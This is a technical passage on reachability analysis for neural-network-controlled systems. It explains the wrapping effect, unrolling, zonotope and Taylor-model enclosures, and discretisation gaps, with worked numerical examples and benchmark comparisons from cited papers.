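The recursive method encloses one step and uses the result as the input set for the next. Let E(X) be the set that a tool computes from X, which is guaranteed to contain g(X). The tool starts with Y₀ = X₀ and computes Yₖ₊₁ = E(Yₖ).

Soundness follows by induction. The true reachable sets are R₀ = X₀ and Rₖ₊₁ = g(Rₖ). Y₀ contains R₀ because the two are equal. Suppose Yₖ contains Rₖ. Then g(Yₖ) contains g(Rₖ), because a larger input set can only add outputs, and E(Yₖ) contains g(Yₖ). So Yₖ₊₁ contains Rₖ₊₁. If disturbances act on the system, the same argument works as long as E(Yₖ) contains the outputs of g for every state in Yₖ and every admissible disturbance.

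With a set representation of fixed size, k steps take about k times as long as one. But the proof doesn't establish how tight the sets are. Yₖ usually includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step computes their successors too.

### The wrapping effect

The wrapping effect is the growth in the computed set caused by enclosing it again at every step. It can ruin an analysis even when g is linear and every enclosure is as tight as possible. Suppose g rotates the plane by 45 degrees about the origin, and the initial set is the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1]. After one step, the square's corners lie on the axes at distance √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. If the tool can only store boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the smallest box that contains the square is [-1.41, 1.41] × [-1.41, 1.41]. Each further step widens the box by the same factor of √2. After eight steps the true square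 is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

A zonotope avoids it here because a linear map transforms the generators exactly. Polytopes with more faces can also work. If the tool also bounds the two diagonal directions, it can represent both the upright and the tilted square exactly. Those directions suit this rotation but not every map, so Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, adapt the polytope's shape to the system.

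Excess width does more damage when the controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right". If the computed set extends just past the boundary between two actions, the tool has to follow both, even if the true set stays on one side. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) describe such controllers as particularly hard to verify for this reason. They convert the network into a decision tree that makes exactly the same choices. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast on a cart that balances a pole.

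### Ten steps of the running example

The running example has one dimension, so no corners can turn outward, and any excess comes from how the tool encloses the network. If the current set is [-r, r], interval arithmetic bounds the command by [-2r, 2r] and the next state by [-r, r] + 0.25[-2r, 2r] = [-1.5r, 1.5r]. The computed set therefore grows by 50% at every step, even though the true set halves.

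The linear relaxation with α = 0.5 gives N(x) ∈ -2x + [-r, r]. Substituting this into g gives 0.5x + [-0.25r, 0.25r], which lies in [-0.75r, 0.75r]. For a general α, the linear bounds from CROWN are N(x) ∈ -(1 + 2α)x + [-r, r], so the next radius is (1 - 0.5α)r.

| Enclosure of the network | Range of N on [-1, 1] | Factor per step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [-2, 2] | 1.5 | 58 |
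| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [-2, 2] | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | [-3, 3] | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Quadratic approximation | [-2.5, 2.5] | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [-4, 4] | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Truth | [-2, 2] | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A tighter range for the network can therefore give a worse result for the loop. The three linear bounds rank in reverse order on the loop. The one with the tightest range never shrinks the set, while the one with the loosest range gives the exact answer. Intervals also have the exact range, but they give the worst result of all for the loop.

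This happens because the largest next state depends on which command goes with which state. Interval arithmetic combines the state r with the command 2r, although the network outputs 2r only at -r. With α = 1, the upper bound on the command is -3x + r, which is exact at x = r, where the next state is largest. At x = -r the bound is 4r instead of 2r, but the state there is so low that the excess does not raise the bound on the largest next state. A verifier that tunes α should therefore optimise the bound on the next state, not the bound on the command.

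### Bounding the network and the plant together

Reach-LP, a method from Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, applies this idea to plants of the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + c, where u is the network's command. To bound the next state in a direction a (for a box, each coordinate axis in both directions), it does the following:

1. Use CROWN to compute linear lower and upper bounds on each command over the current set.
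2. Check the sign of each entry of aB, which shows whether raising that command moves the state further in direction a. Take the upper bound for commands with a positive entry and the lower bound for the others.
3. Substitute these bounds into the plant's formula. The result has the form a·x(k+1) ≤ m·x(k) + d.
4. Maximise the right-hand side over the current set. For a polytope this is a linear program. For a box with centre p and half-widths h, the maximum is simply m·p + |m|·h + d.

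In the running example with α = 0.5, these steps give the factor 0.75.

Reach-SDP, which Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a tighter relaxation that takes longer to compute. The equation y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y - x) = 0. The last one contains products of variables, which make the problem non-convex. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these variables, which grows with the number of neurons, be positive semidefinite. This condition is convex, and all genuine products satisfy it.

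Everett and colleagues compared the methods over five steps of a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the network controls. The network had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. They measured the error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box containing the simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN range, then plant | 0.023 | 654,556 |
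| Refined interval range, then plant | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, start set split into 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, start set split into 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

The first method and Reach-LP both use CROWN, but the first reduces CROWN's bounds to a range before it applies the plant's formula, and its error is about 400 times that of Reach-LP. Reach-SDP has about an eighth of the error of Reach-LP but takes 2,500 times as long. With the start set split, Reach-LP has a smaller error than unsplit Reach-SDP and still takes much less time. Even an error of 34 is large, because it means that the computed box is on average about six times as wide per side as the box around the simulated states.

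The difference in running time grows with network depth. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. Reach-LP also bounded 12 steps of a quadrotor model with six state variables in 0.11 seconds, with noise on both the sensors and the motion. It took about 25 seconds on a model of an International Space Station component with 270 state variables.

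Reach-LP is still recursive. It keeps the link between state and command within a step, but then stores the result as a box or polytope with fixed face directions, so the wrapping effect remains. Everett and colleagues list the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem and suggest computing several steps at once.

### Unrolling the loop

Since k passes through a network g are equivalent to one pass through a deeper network made of k copies of g, a tool can unroll the loop and enclose x(k) directly from X₀, without storing any intermediate set as a box. For the rotation, the product of eight rotation matrices is the identity, so a method that carries linear bounds through all eight copies returns the original square. Unrolling does not tighten the bounds from interval propagation, because that method forms a new box at every layer.

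Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) proved in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* that unrolling never gives looser bounds than recursion when the method bounds the output by solving an optimisation problem in which each layer has its own constraints, such as the triangle around a ReLU. Such methods include linear programming, exact mixed-integer methods and backward linear bounds.

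In the unrolled problem, the variables describe one run through all k steps. In the recursive problem, the intermediate state can be any point in the box from the previous step. Every solution of the unrolled problem is also a solution of the recursive one, because its intermediate states lie in those boxes. The recursive problem has further solutions, such as those that start from a corner of a box that no run reaches. A maximum over more candidates can't be smaller, so the recursive bound is at least as loose as the unrolled one.

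Adding faces to the intermediate polytopes removes some of these extra solutions. Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap with eight faces than with four on a network that imitates an oscillator with two state variables. The gap is zero for these methods in the running example, because a convex set of numbers is an interval.

They also found a method for which unrolling makes the result worse. Forward linear bounds describe every neuron by a lower and an upper linear function of the initial state. The running example shows how this can fail. With α = 0.5, the bounds on the first state are

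0.5x₀ - 0.25 ≤ x(1) ≤ 0.5x₀ + 0.25.

The second step uses x(1) three times, once directly and once in each neuron. The unrolled forward method substitutes a lower or upper bound for x(1) separately each time, as if the three copies could differ, and ends with a radius of 0.81. The recursive method treats x(1) as a new variable at the start of the second step, so the copies cancel, and it ends with a radius of 0.56. This discards the dependence of x(1) on x₀ but preserves the fact that the three copies are equal.

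Unrolling can tighten the bounds considerably where the theorem applies. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate, in steps of 0.05 seconds, a cart that balances a pole under an existing controller. With linear programming, the recursive bounds became too loose to be useful within eight steps, while the unrolled bounds were still informative after 30. The unrolled analysis took 161.3 seconds for the first eight steps, compared with 3.1 seconds for the recursive analysis.

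The result also depends on how tight the relaxation is. A second cart-pole experiment, whose model had a separate network controller and disturbances, used backward linear bounds, which are faster but looser than linear programming. Unrolling gave tighter sets and took 2.22 seconds, compared with 1.01 without it, but after three steps both analyses were too loose to use.

### Unrolling a few steps at a time

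The unrolled network for k steps has k times as many layers, so backward linear bounds take roughly k² times as long, and exact methods can take exponentially longer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend making the number of unrolled steps a setting, as large as time and memory allow. A tool can unroll m steps, store the result as a simple set, and start again from that set.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, did this for controllers that work from camera images. No formula describes every image a camera might take, so they replaced the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the vehicle's state and a few variables describing the surroundings. The loop then consists of the image generator, the controller and the plant. Their proofs cover only the images the generator can produce.

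One method divides the state space into rectangular cells and records which cells the system can reach. A set that touches part of a cell counts as filling all of it, which is a severe form of wrapping. Unrolling m steps at a time limits this rounding to once every m steps. The tool must still compute the steps in between to check whether the system passes through an unsafe state.

Their first test used an aircraft steering along a taxiway, with a grid of 128 × 128 cells. The earlier method, which they extended, bounded the steering command separately from the state. Starting from a single cell, its reachable set covered 55 cells after two steps. Analysing network and plant together reduced this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 25. From a large starting set, the reachable set eventually stopped changing in all three versions, at 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with the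 joint analysis and 240 with two-step unrolling.

α,β-CROWN failed on the taxiway problem when they added the plant to the network as a final layer. The plant's formula contains a tangent, and the first rough bounds on its input extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They instead computed the network's output exactly as star sets and approximated the plant by a linear function with an error bound.

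The second test was an emergency brake, with distances up to 60 metres, speeds up to 30 metres per second and 100 × 100 cells. Simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells. Without unrolling, the method could not prove any cell safe, even at large distances and almost no speed. A car in the slowest row moves at most 0.015 metres per step, but its computed set touches the next cell and is then enlarged to include that whole cell, which is 0.6 metres long. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more than three steps took too long to be practical.

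Cai and colleagues also reduced the controller's rate from 20 readings per second to 5. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further between roundings. The slower controller was easier to verify but braked slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation.

### Exact sets over many steps

Unrolling also makes exact answers possible for ReLU networks. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with one hidden layer of 12 neurons to imitate a damped pendulum in steps of 0.1 seconds, and joined 50 copies into one network of 600 neurons. Polyhedral marching found 2,781 linear pieces on the start set and computed their images in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop.

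The start set contained all angles up to 90 degrees and all speeds up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. Every state in the set returned to it after 50 steps. By induction, the learned system is also back in the set after 100 steps, 150 steps and so on without limit, though it may leave the set in between.

The number of pieces depends on what the map does to the state space. In the running example, ten steps contain 20 ReLUs, which have about a million conceivable activation patterns, but the composed map still has only two pieces because halving a number does not change its sign. A map that folds the space can produce many more. The tent map, 2 ReLU(x) - 4 ReLU(x - ½), rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Each application doubles the number of pieces, so 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵.

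A hybrid zonotope stores such a collection of pieces without listing them. It has continuous symbols in [-1, 1], binary symbols that are either -1 or 1, and linear equations that the symbols must satisfy. The graph of ReLU on [-1, 1] consists of two line segments, and one binary symbol is enough to choose between them. With m binary symbols, a hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2ᵐ convex pieces. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, show that hybrid zonotopes can represent a ReLU network exactly, and use this representation to compute exact reachable sets of feedback loops.

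A hybrid zonotope grows only in proportion to the number of undecided ReLUs, but checking whether it touches an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. This can take exponential time in the number of binary symbols, and each step of the loop adds more of them.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the recursive method to recurrent networks, which keep a memory from one step to the next. Storing only the set of current states fails for these networks because the next state also depends on the memory. The extended method combines sets in a way that preserves shared symbols, so each memory value stays linked to the states that can occur with it. Storing the memory in a separate set would also be sound but would lose this link. The method also keeps a set of pairs (x(1), x(t)) of initial and current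 states. This gives exact sets without building one large unrolled network, though the number of symbols still grows with every step.

To limit the growth, Zhang and Xu set a maximum number of binary symbols and replace the remaining ReLUs with convex relaxations. They rank the undecided ReLUs by the area of the triangle around the graph, which is ½|l|u for a neuron with input interval [l, u]. In the running example, this area falls from 0.5 on [-1, 1] to 0.005 on [-0.1, 0.1]. Relaxing a neuron therefore adds much less error once the loop has brought the states close to zero.

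### Reducing the number of generators

Ordinary zonotopes also gain a generator for each undecided ReLU at every step. The running example has 21 generators after ten steps, and a controller with 200 undecided neurons at each step could add 10,000 in 50 steps. Tools therefore replace the zonotope from time to time with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

A common rule, which Antoine Girard proposed in 2005, selects the generators that are shortest or closest to a coordinate axis and replaces them with a box. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the selected generators' entries in that coordinate. In n dimensions, the box has n generators, however many it replaces. The new set contains the old one, so the induction proof still holds.

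The reduction loses the correlation between coordinates. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1), (0.08, 0.09) and (0.05, 0.04) each move x and y almost equally, and together they change y - x by at most 0.02. The box around them has half-widths (0.23, 0.23) and allows y - x to change by up to 0.46. A controller that responds to the difference between two positions, such as the gap between two cars, would then have an input with 23 times as much uncertainty.

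Reduction therefore brings back the wrapping effect, but less often. If a tool reduces the rotating square to a box after every step, the box is about a million times too wide after 40 steps, compared with 16 times if the tool reduces only after every fifth step.

In a loop that pulls states together, older generators shrink at every step, so merging them adds little width. After ten steps of the running example with α = 0.5, the radius is 0.056, of which the last step's relaxation error contributes 0.019 and the initial state 0.001. A rule that merges the shortest generators first would therefore merge the initial state's symbol early. This hardly affects the size of the set, but it erases the record of which initial states lead to which part of the set, which an engineer needs to trace a suspected violation back to the initial states.

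## Enclosing the flow of the plant over one control period

In the running example, the plant's state at time t is x₀ + tu while the command u is constant. Most plants obey an equation dx/dt = f(x, u) whose solutions have no such simple formula. Ordinary numerical solvers approximate one solution at a time and estimate their error without proving a bound on it. A verifier has to enclose the solutions from every starting state at once.

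Sample-and-hold makes the flow easier to enclose because the command u jumps only at the boundaries between control periods. Within a period the solution is smooth if f is, so Taylor's theorem applies. The tool divides each period into one or more integration steps of length h. The network's output is usually known only as a range of commands, so u is uncertain too, and the tool can treat it as an extra state with du/dt = 0.

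Each step must produce a set that encloses the states at its end, which becomes the start set of the next step. It must also produce a set that encloses the states at every moment during the step, because a collision can happen partway through. Together, the sets that cover whole steps enclose the flowpipe, which Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, define as all states reached by a given time.

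### A box that contains the whole step

Taylor's theorem gives the error of a truncated expansion in terms of a derivative of the solution somewhere within the step. Bounding that derivative requires a rough enclosure of the solution over the whole step. The tool finds one by choosing a candidate box and testing whether it contains the solution throughout the step.

The solution satisfies x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds. While x stays in a box B, the integral is t times an average of values in f(B). This suggests the Picard test: if

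X₀ + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B,

where interval arithmetic evaluates the left side, then every solution that starts in X₀ stays in B throughout the step.

The proof avoids circularity by starting from an arbitrary curve in B instead of the solution. If we put such a curve into the right-hand side of the integral equation, the test guarantees that the result is another curve in B. Repeating this gives a sequence of curves that converges to the solution, provided f has a bounded slope on B. Since B includes its boundary, the limit lies in B too.

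For dx/dt = -x with start set [0.9, 1.1] and h = 0.1, a first guess might be B = [0.7, 1.1]. Then f(B) = [-1.1, -0.7], and multiplying by [0, 0.1] gives [-0.11, 0]. Adding the start set gives [0.79, 1.1], which lies inside B, so the test passes. The smaller box [0.79, 1.1] is also a valid enclosure, and repeating the calculation with it gives the same box. The solutions actually cover [0.8144, 1.1] during the step. A guess of [0.85, 1.1] would fail the test, and the tool would have to try a larger box or a shorter step.

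Ramon Moore developed this method in the 1960s. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, point out that the test limits the step size to about what the explicit Euler method allows, however many Taylor terms the tool uses afterwards. In the example, no box passes the test once h reaches 1. For dx/dt = -1000x the limit is 0.001, so a plant with one very fast component needs tiny steps even after that component has decayed.

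### A Taylor expansion in time

With a box for the whole step, the tool can bound the remainder of a Taylor expansion. For dx/dt = -x the second derivative is x itself, so

x(0.1) = x₀ - 0.1x₀ + 0.005 x(s) for some time s in the step.

Since x(s) lies in [0.79, 1.1], the last term lies in [0.00395, 0.0055]. The first two terms add up to 0.9x₀, which lies in [0.81, 0.99]. The state at the end of the step therefore lies in approximately [0.8140, 0.9955], and the true set is [0.8144, 0.9953]. The box from the Picard test can be crude because the tool multiplies it by 0.005. Using the original guess, [0.7, 1.1], would have reduced the lower bound by only 0.0005.

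The result is much worse if the program bounds x₀ and -0.1x₀ separately. It then computes [0.9, 1.1] + [-0.11, -0.09] + [0.00395, 0.0055] = [0.79395, 1.0155], which is wider than the start set even though all solutions are moving closer together. This is the same dependency loss that made interval arithmetic fail on the discrete loop. After ten steps, the true set is [0.331, 0.405], while adding the x₀ terms first gives [0.329, 0.406] and bounding them separately gives [0.092, 0.643]. Neher and colleagues note that the enclosures in Moore's direct method can only grow.

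For other plants, the program obtains the higher derivatives from the differential equation. In Mountain Car, the speed v changes at the rate 0.0015u - 0.0025 cos(3p), where p is the position. Differentiating again gives 0.0075 sin(3p)v, because u is constant and dp/dt = v. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to program code, can compute these derivatives to any order. RINO evaluates them with zonotopes, so the terms of the expansion share symbols and can cancel, as Goubault and Putot explain in *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*.

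### Taylor models of the flow

The flow is a function of the initial state as well as time, and a Taylor model can represent both. Flow\*, a tool that several neural network verifiers use for the plant, builds this model by applying the Picard iteration to polynomials. For dx/dt = -x, it starts with the constant x₀ and integrates repeatedly:

x₀ → x₀ - x₀t → x₀ - x₀t + x₀t²/2.

The remainder requires a guess and a test, just as the box did. Suppose we guess that the last polynomial is within ±0.00021 of the solution for all t up to 0.1. Putting the polynomial and this error into the integral equation reproduces the polynomial and two leftover terms. The cubic term, -x₀t³/6, lies in [-0.000184, 0], and the integral of the guessed error lies in [-0.000021, 0.000021]. Their sum, [-0.000205, 0.000021], lies inside the guess, so it is a valid remainder. At t = 0.1 we get

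x(0.1) ∈ 0.905x₀ + [-0.000205, 0.000021].

The same model is valid at every time in the step, so it also supplies that step's part of the flowpipe. Unlike a box, it represents how the final state depends on x₀.

In this example the flow is linear in x₀. A nonlinear plant bends the set, and the model needs higher powers of x₀ to follow it. A body slowing down under air drag obeys dx/dt = -x², and its speed at time 1 is x₀/(1 + x₀). For x₀ = 1 + δ, this is

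1/2 + δ/4 - δ²/8 + δ³/16 - …

If δ lies in [-0.1, 0.1], a model that is linear in the initial state has an error of about 0.001, which the remainder has to cover. If δ lies in [-0.5, 0.5], the error is about 0.04, and including the quadratic term reduces it to roughly 0.01.

TMJets, which analyses the plant in the software suite JuliaReach, has separate settings for the order in time and the order in the initial state. It also has a tolerance, and it chooses the step length h so that the last terms of the time expansion stay below that tolerance. At order 5, reducing the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes the steps about 16 times shorter. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings that JuliaReach's developers chose for a yearly competition on neural network control loops. The developers used order 3 or 5 in time and tolerances between 0.5 and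 10⁻⁹, but only order 1 in the initial state. With order 1, the remainder has to cover all the nonlinear dependence on the initial state, which works when the start set is small or the tool splits it into small pieces.

Taylor models are easy to misuse when f contains functions such as sine or the exponential. Neher and colleagues give an example with e^(cos x), for x in [-0.693, 0.693]. They take a quadratic model of the exponential that is valid on the same interval and insert a model of the cosine. At x = 0 the result is [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the true value, e ≈ 2.718. The enclosure fails because cos 0 = 1 lies outside the domain of the exponential's model. Extending that domain to [-1, 1] makes the enclosure correct but quadruples the model's remainder.

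### Linearising the plant

CORA simplifies the differential equation instead of approximating its solution. At each step it replaces f by a linear function around the centre of the current set, and adds an error set Ψ that covers the difference:

dx/dt ∈ Ax + Bu + w + Ψ.

For a linear equation, multiplying the start set by the matrix exponential e^(Ah) gives the effect of the initial state, and zonotopes can represent this product without wrapping. The difficulty is that Ψ depends on which states the system reaches during the step, and these depend on Ψ. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, describe the usual procedure:

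1. Compute the reachable set of the linear equation without Ψ.
2. Guess an error set and enlarge it by a constant factor.
3. Bound the actual linearisation error over all states that the system could reach under the guess.
4. If the actual error lies outside the guess, enlarge the guess and repeat step 3.
5. Compute how far the actual error could move the state during the step, and add this to the set from step 1.
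6. Reduce the number of generators.

For the drag equation dx/dt = -x², with x starting in [0.9, 1.1] and h = 0.1, we linearise around the centre, x = 1. Since -x² = 1 - 2x - (x - 1)², the linearisation error is -(x - 1)². If we guess that this error lies in [-0.04, 0], the linear equation with the error added keeps x between 0.823 and 1.1 during the step. On that range the actual error lies in [-0.0311, 0], so the guess was large enough. Using this smaller interval gives a final set of [0.8246, 0.9913], compared with a true set of [0.8257, 0.9910].

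This method treats Ψ as independent of the state, although here the error is a function of x. CORA can instead keep the quadratic terms and compute them from the current set, so the part of the error that depends on the state at the start of the step stays correlated with that state. This requires polynomial zonotopes, since a convex set would lose most of the benefit. This version starts each guess from the previous step's error set. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) gives default settings for it and recommends at most 50 generators per state variable, which is 600 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

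To cover the times within a step, CORA takes the convex hull of the sets at the start and end and enlarges it to allow for curved trajectories. Only the set at the end goes into the next step, so this enlargement doesn't accumulate.

### Keeping remainders small over many steps

A remainder of 10⁻⁶ is harmless after one step but can grow over later ones. Moore's standard example is the undamped oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = -x, whose flow rotates the plane. In the previous section, eight rotations of 45 degrees, with a new upright box after each, widened a box by a factor of 16. As the steps in a full turn get shorter, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. A Taylor model's polynomial rotates without wrapping, but its remainder is normally an upright box, so at this rate a remainder of 10⁻⁶ grows to about 0.0005 after one turn and about 150 after three.

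One remedy is preconditioning, which stores the remainder in coordinates that move with the flow. For the oscillator, the coordinate axes rotate with the set, so the box always fits. Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz introduced several versions for Taylor models, and *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews them. Parallelepiped preconditioning uses the linear part of the flow as the coordinate system. This can fail if the flow squeezes the axes together. If the axes are (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), a vertical error of 0.00001 becomes an error of 0.01 along each axis, and the enclosure then allows a horizontal error of 0.02. "Blunting" widens the angle between such axes, and QR preconditioning replaces them with perpendicular ones, which fit the set less closely but avoid this amplification.

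Shrink wrapping moves the remainder into the polynomial. If x₀ = 1 + 0.1ε, the Taylor model from above is 0.905 + 0.0905ε plus a remainder of at most about ±0.0002. The slightly larger set 0.905 + 0.0908ε contains that Taylor model and needs no remainder, so later steps can transform the whole set as a polynomial. But a given ε no longer stands for one particular initial state.

Proving that the enlarged polynomial covers the old set is harder in several dimensions. In *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, Bünger (2017) found a flaw in Makino and Berz's original theorem, gave examples that expose it, and proved a corrected version. A program that follows the original theorem could therefore return a set that misses some reachable states.

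Symbolic remainders work more like zonotopes. The tool stores each step's remainder separately, along with the product of all the linear maps applied to it since, and forms a box only to compute a bound. After one full turn of the oscillator, this product is the identity, so the remainder from the first step is back to its original size. The list of remainders grows with every step, so the tool must occasionally merge some of them.

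These techniques can be combined. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that run several rounds of gradient descent at each control step. It applies shrink wrapping to the plant's state when the state's remainder grows too large, and propagates remainders symbolically through the gradient descent. None of these techniques removes wrapping altogether, and according to *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues), no algorithm for nonlinear differential equations can.

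### Why shorter steps don't always help

For an ordinary numerical solver, a shorter step means a smaller error until rounding takes over. For a set-based method, each step also adds a roughly fixed loss from storing the result in a simpler form. Suppose one step loses ch^(p+1) to the approximation and r to the simplification. Over a time T there are T/h steps, so the total is about

T(chᵖ + r/h),

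ignoring how earlier errors grow. This is smallest at h = (r/(pc))^(1/(p+1)), and below that length the simplification dominates. Wetzlinger and colleagues describe the same trade-off for CORA's method, where the simplification is the reduction of generators. Their algorithm chooses the step length and the other settings automatically as it runs.

Goubault and Putot ran RINO on a set of benchmarks with steps of 0.05 and 0.01 and found that the shorter step did not necessarily improve precision. Their plants B1 and B3 each have two state variables and a tanh controller.

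| Benchmark | Step | Width of x₁ | Width of x₂ | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.7 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| B3 | 0.05 | 0.0274 | 0.0168 | 1.3 |
| B3 | 0.01 | 0.0256 | 0.0158 | 7.8 |

For B1, the shorter step doubled the width of one variable's enclosure and quadrupled the other's. For B3, it narrowed both by about 6% but took six times as much computation. On other benchmarks, the running time grew by as little as a factor of 1.5, because how often RINO has to analyse the network depends on the control period, which did not change.

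RINO works better with longer steps, but not every tool does. Verisig 2.0, which uses Flow\* for the plant, became too imprecise to finish on 10 of 12 benchmarks when Goubault and Putot fixed its step at 0.05. Its developers had kept the step between 0.001 and 0.02.

### Computation

A higher order in time allows longer steps. For dx/dt = -x near x = 1, an error of 10⁻⁶ per step allows a step of about 0.018 at order 2 and 0.30 at order 5. The work per step grows roughly with the square of the order, because multiplying two truncated series means multiplying most pairs of their terms, so order 5 takes less total work than order 2 here. From order 9 on, the Picard test's limit of 1 restricts the step more than the error does, so adding terms no longer lengthens it. A short control period, such as the 0.02 seconds in one cart-pole benchmark from the competition, can make even moderate orders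 unnecessary.

Raising the order in the initial state takes more computation than raising the order in time. With 12 state variables, a Taylor model of order 1 in the state and 5 in time has up to 78 coefficients for each variable. Order 4 in the state raises this to 10,920. Linearisation avoids these large polynomials, but bounding its error requires up to 936 second derivatives for 12 equations in 12 variables. Keeping the quadratic terms requires up to 4,368 third derivatives. Many of these derivatives are zero in practice, because each equation usually involves only a few variables.

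These numbers are manageable for mechanical systems. Goubault and Putot report a time of 6.3 seconds for a quadcopter model with Taylor models of order 5. A plant with hundreds of interacting nonlinear variables would be much harder, even with a trivial controller.

### The gap between a discretised map and the flow

Many analyses replace the plant's differential equations with a formula for one time step. The simplest is the forward Euler method, x + hf(x), which Sasaki and colleagues use for the discrete-time versions of the competition's benchmarks. The methods of the previous section then apply directly, but the results hold for the formula and not necessarily for the original plant.

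For dx/dt = -x with h = 0.1, Euler's formula is 0.9x, which maps [0.9, 1.1] to exactly [0.81, 0.99]. The true flow reaches 0.9953 at the end of the step. If states above 0.992 were unsafe at that time, the Euler map could be proved safe even though the plant is unsafe. The validated Taylor step avoids this by adding [0.00395, 0.0055] to Euler's result, an interval that bounds the error in Euler's formula.

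The same correction works for other formulas. If Φ is the discretised map and φ is the true flow over one step, the tool computes a set that contains φ(x) - Φ(x) for every x in the current enclosure, and adds this set at every step. Xie and Alanwar describe this correction for the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which combines four evaluations of f. With the correction, a proof about the discretised map also covers the plant at the sampling times. The times in between need a separate enclosure, because the discretised map does not describe them. For example, an oscillator that completes one full turn per step is in the same state at every sampling time, so the map does not show its motion.

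Xie and Alanwar left out both corrections in their experiments, so their certificates apply only to the map. They argue that the gap shrinks like h⁵ and is far smaller than the other errors they measured. For dx/dt = -x with h = 0.1, the gap is only about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step. Leaving the gap out is reasonable when comparing two polynomial methods, since it affects both equally. To certify a physical plant, one would have to compute the bound, because the order of convergence doesn't determine the size of the error for a given h.

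With Euler's method, the gap can be large enough to change whether a requirement holds. The Mountain Car from the first section is a continuous plant discretized by this method with a step of 1. After 75 steps, the discrete car can be at any position in [-0.825, -0.730]. For the continuous plant at the same time, Goubault and Putot computed an outer enclosure of [-0.782, -0.647]. A requirement that the car be above -0.79 at that time therefore holds for the continuous plant but fails for the discrete one.

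Some discrete formulas have no gap at the sampling times. The running example's map is exact because the velocity is constant during each period, and a vehicle's map is exact if its acceleration is constant between samples. For a linear plant, the matrix exponential gives an exact map. If the plant model is a network trained on data, Taylor's theorem can't bound the gap because there is no differential equation to compare the network with.

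## Passing sets between the network and the plant

In a sample-and-hold loop the network and the plant take turns, and most tools analyse them in turn as well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the common scheme. The tool starts with the set X₀ of initial states and repeats these steps for each control period:

1. Compute the network's inputs from the current state set Xₖ. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the network receives the gap between the cars instead of their two positions.
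2. Enclose the network's outputs on those inputs, and apply any scaling or clipping that turns them into commands. Call the result Uₖ.
3. Treat the command as an extra state with du/dt = 0, and enclose the plant's flow for one control period. This produces one set that covers the whole period and another, Xₖ₊₁, for its end.
4. Check whether the set for the whole period touches an unsafe state.

The same sets can prove that a system reaches a target. If the enclosure at some moment lies entirely inside the target set, every trajectory is in the target at that moment.

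The scheme is sound if every enclosure in it is sound. Its tightness depends largely on which set of state-command pairs step 3 starts from. The simplest choice pairs every state in Xₖ with every command in Uₖ.

### Why two tight methods can fail together

In the running example, the pairs (x, u) that occur for x in [-1, 1] form a line segment from (-1, 2) to (1, -2). Interval arithmetic, the simplest choice, replaces this segment with the rectangle around it. The computed state set then grows to [-1.5, 1.5] in one period, although the network's range and the plant's flow are both exact.

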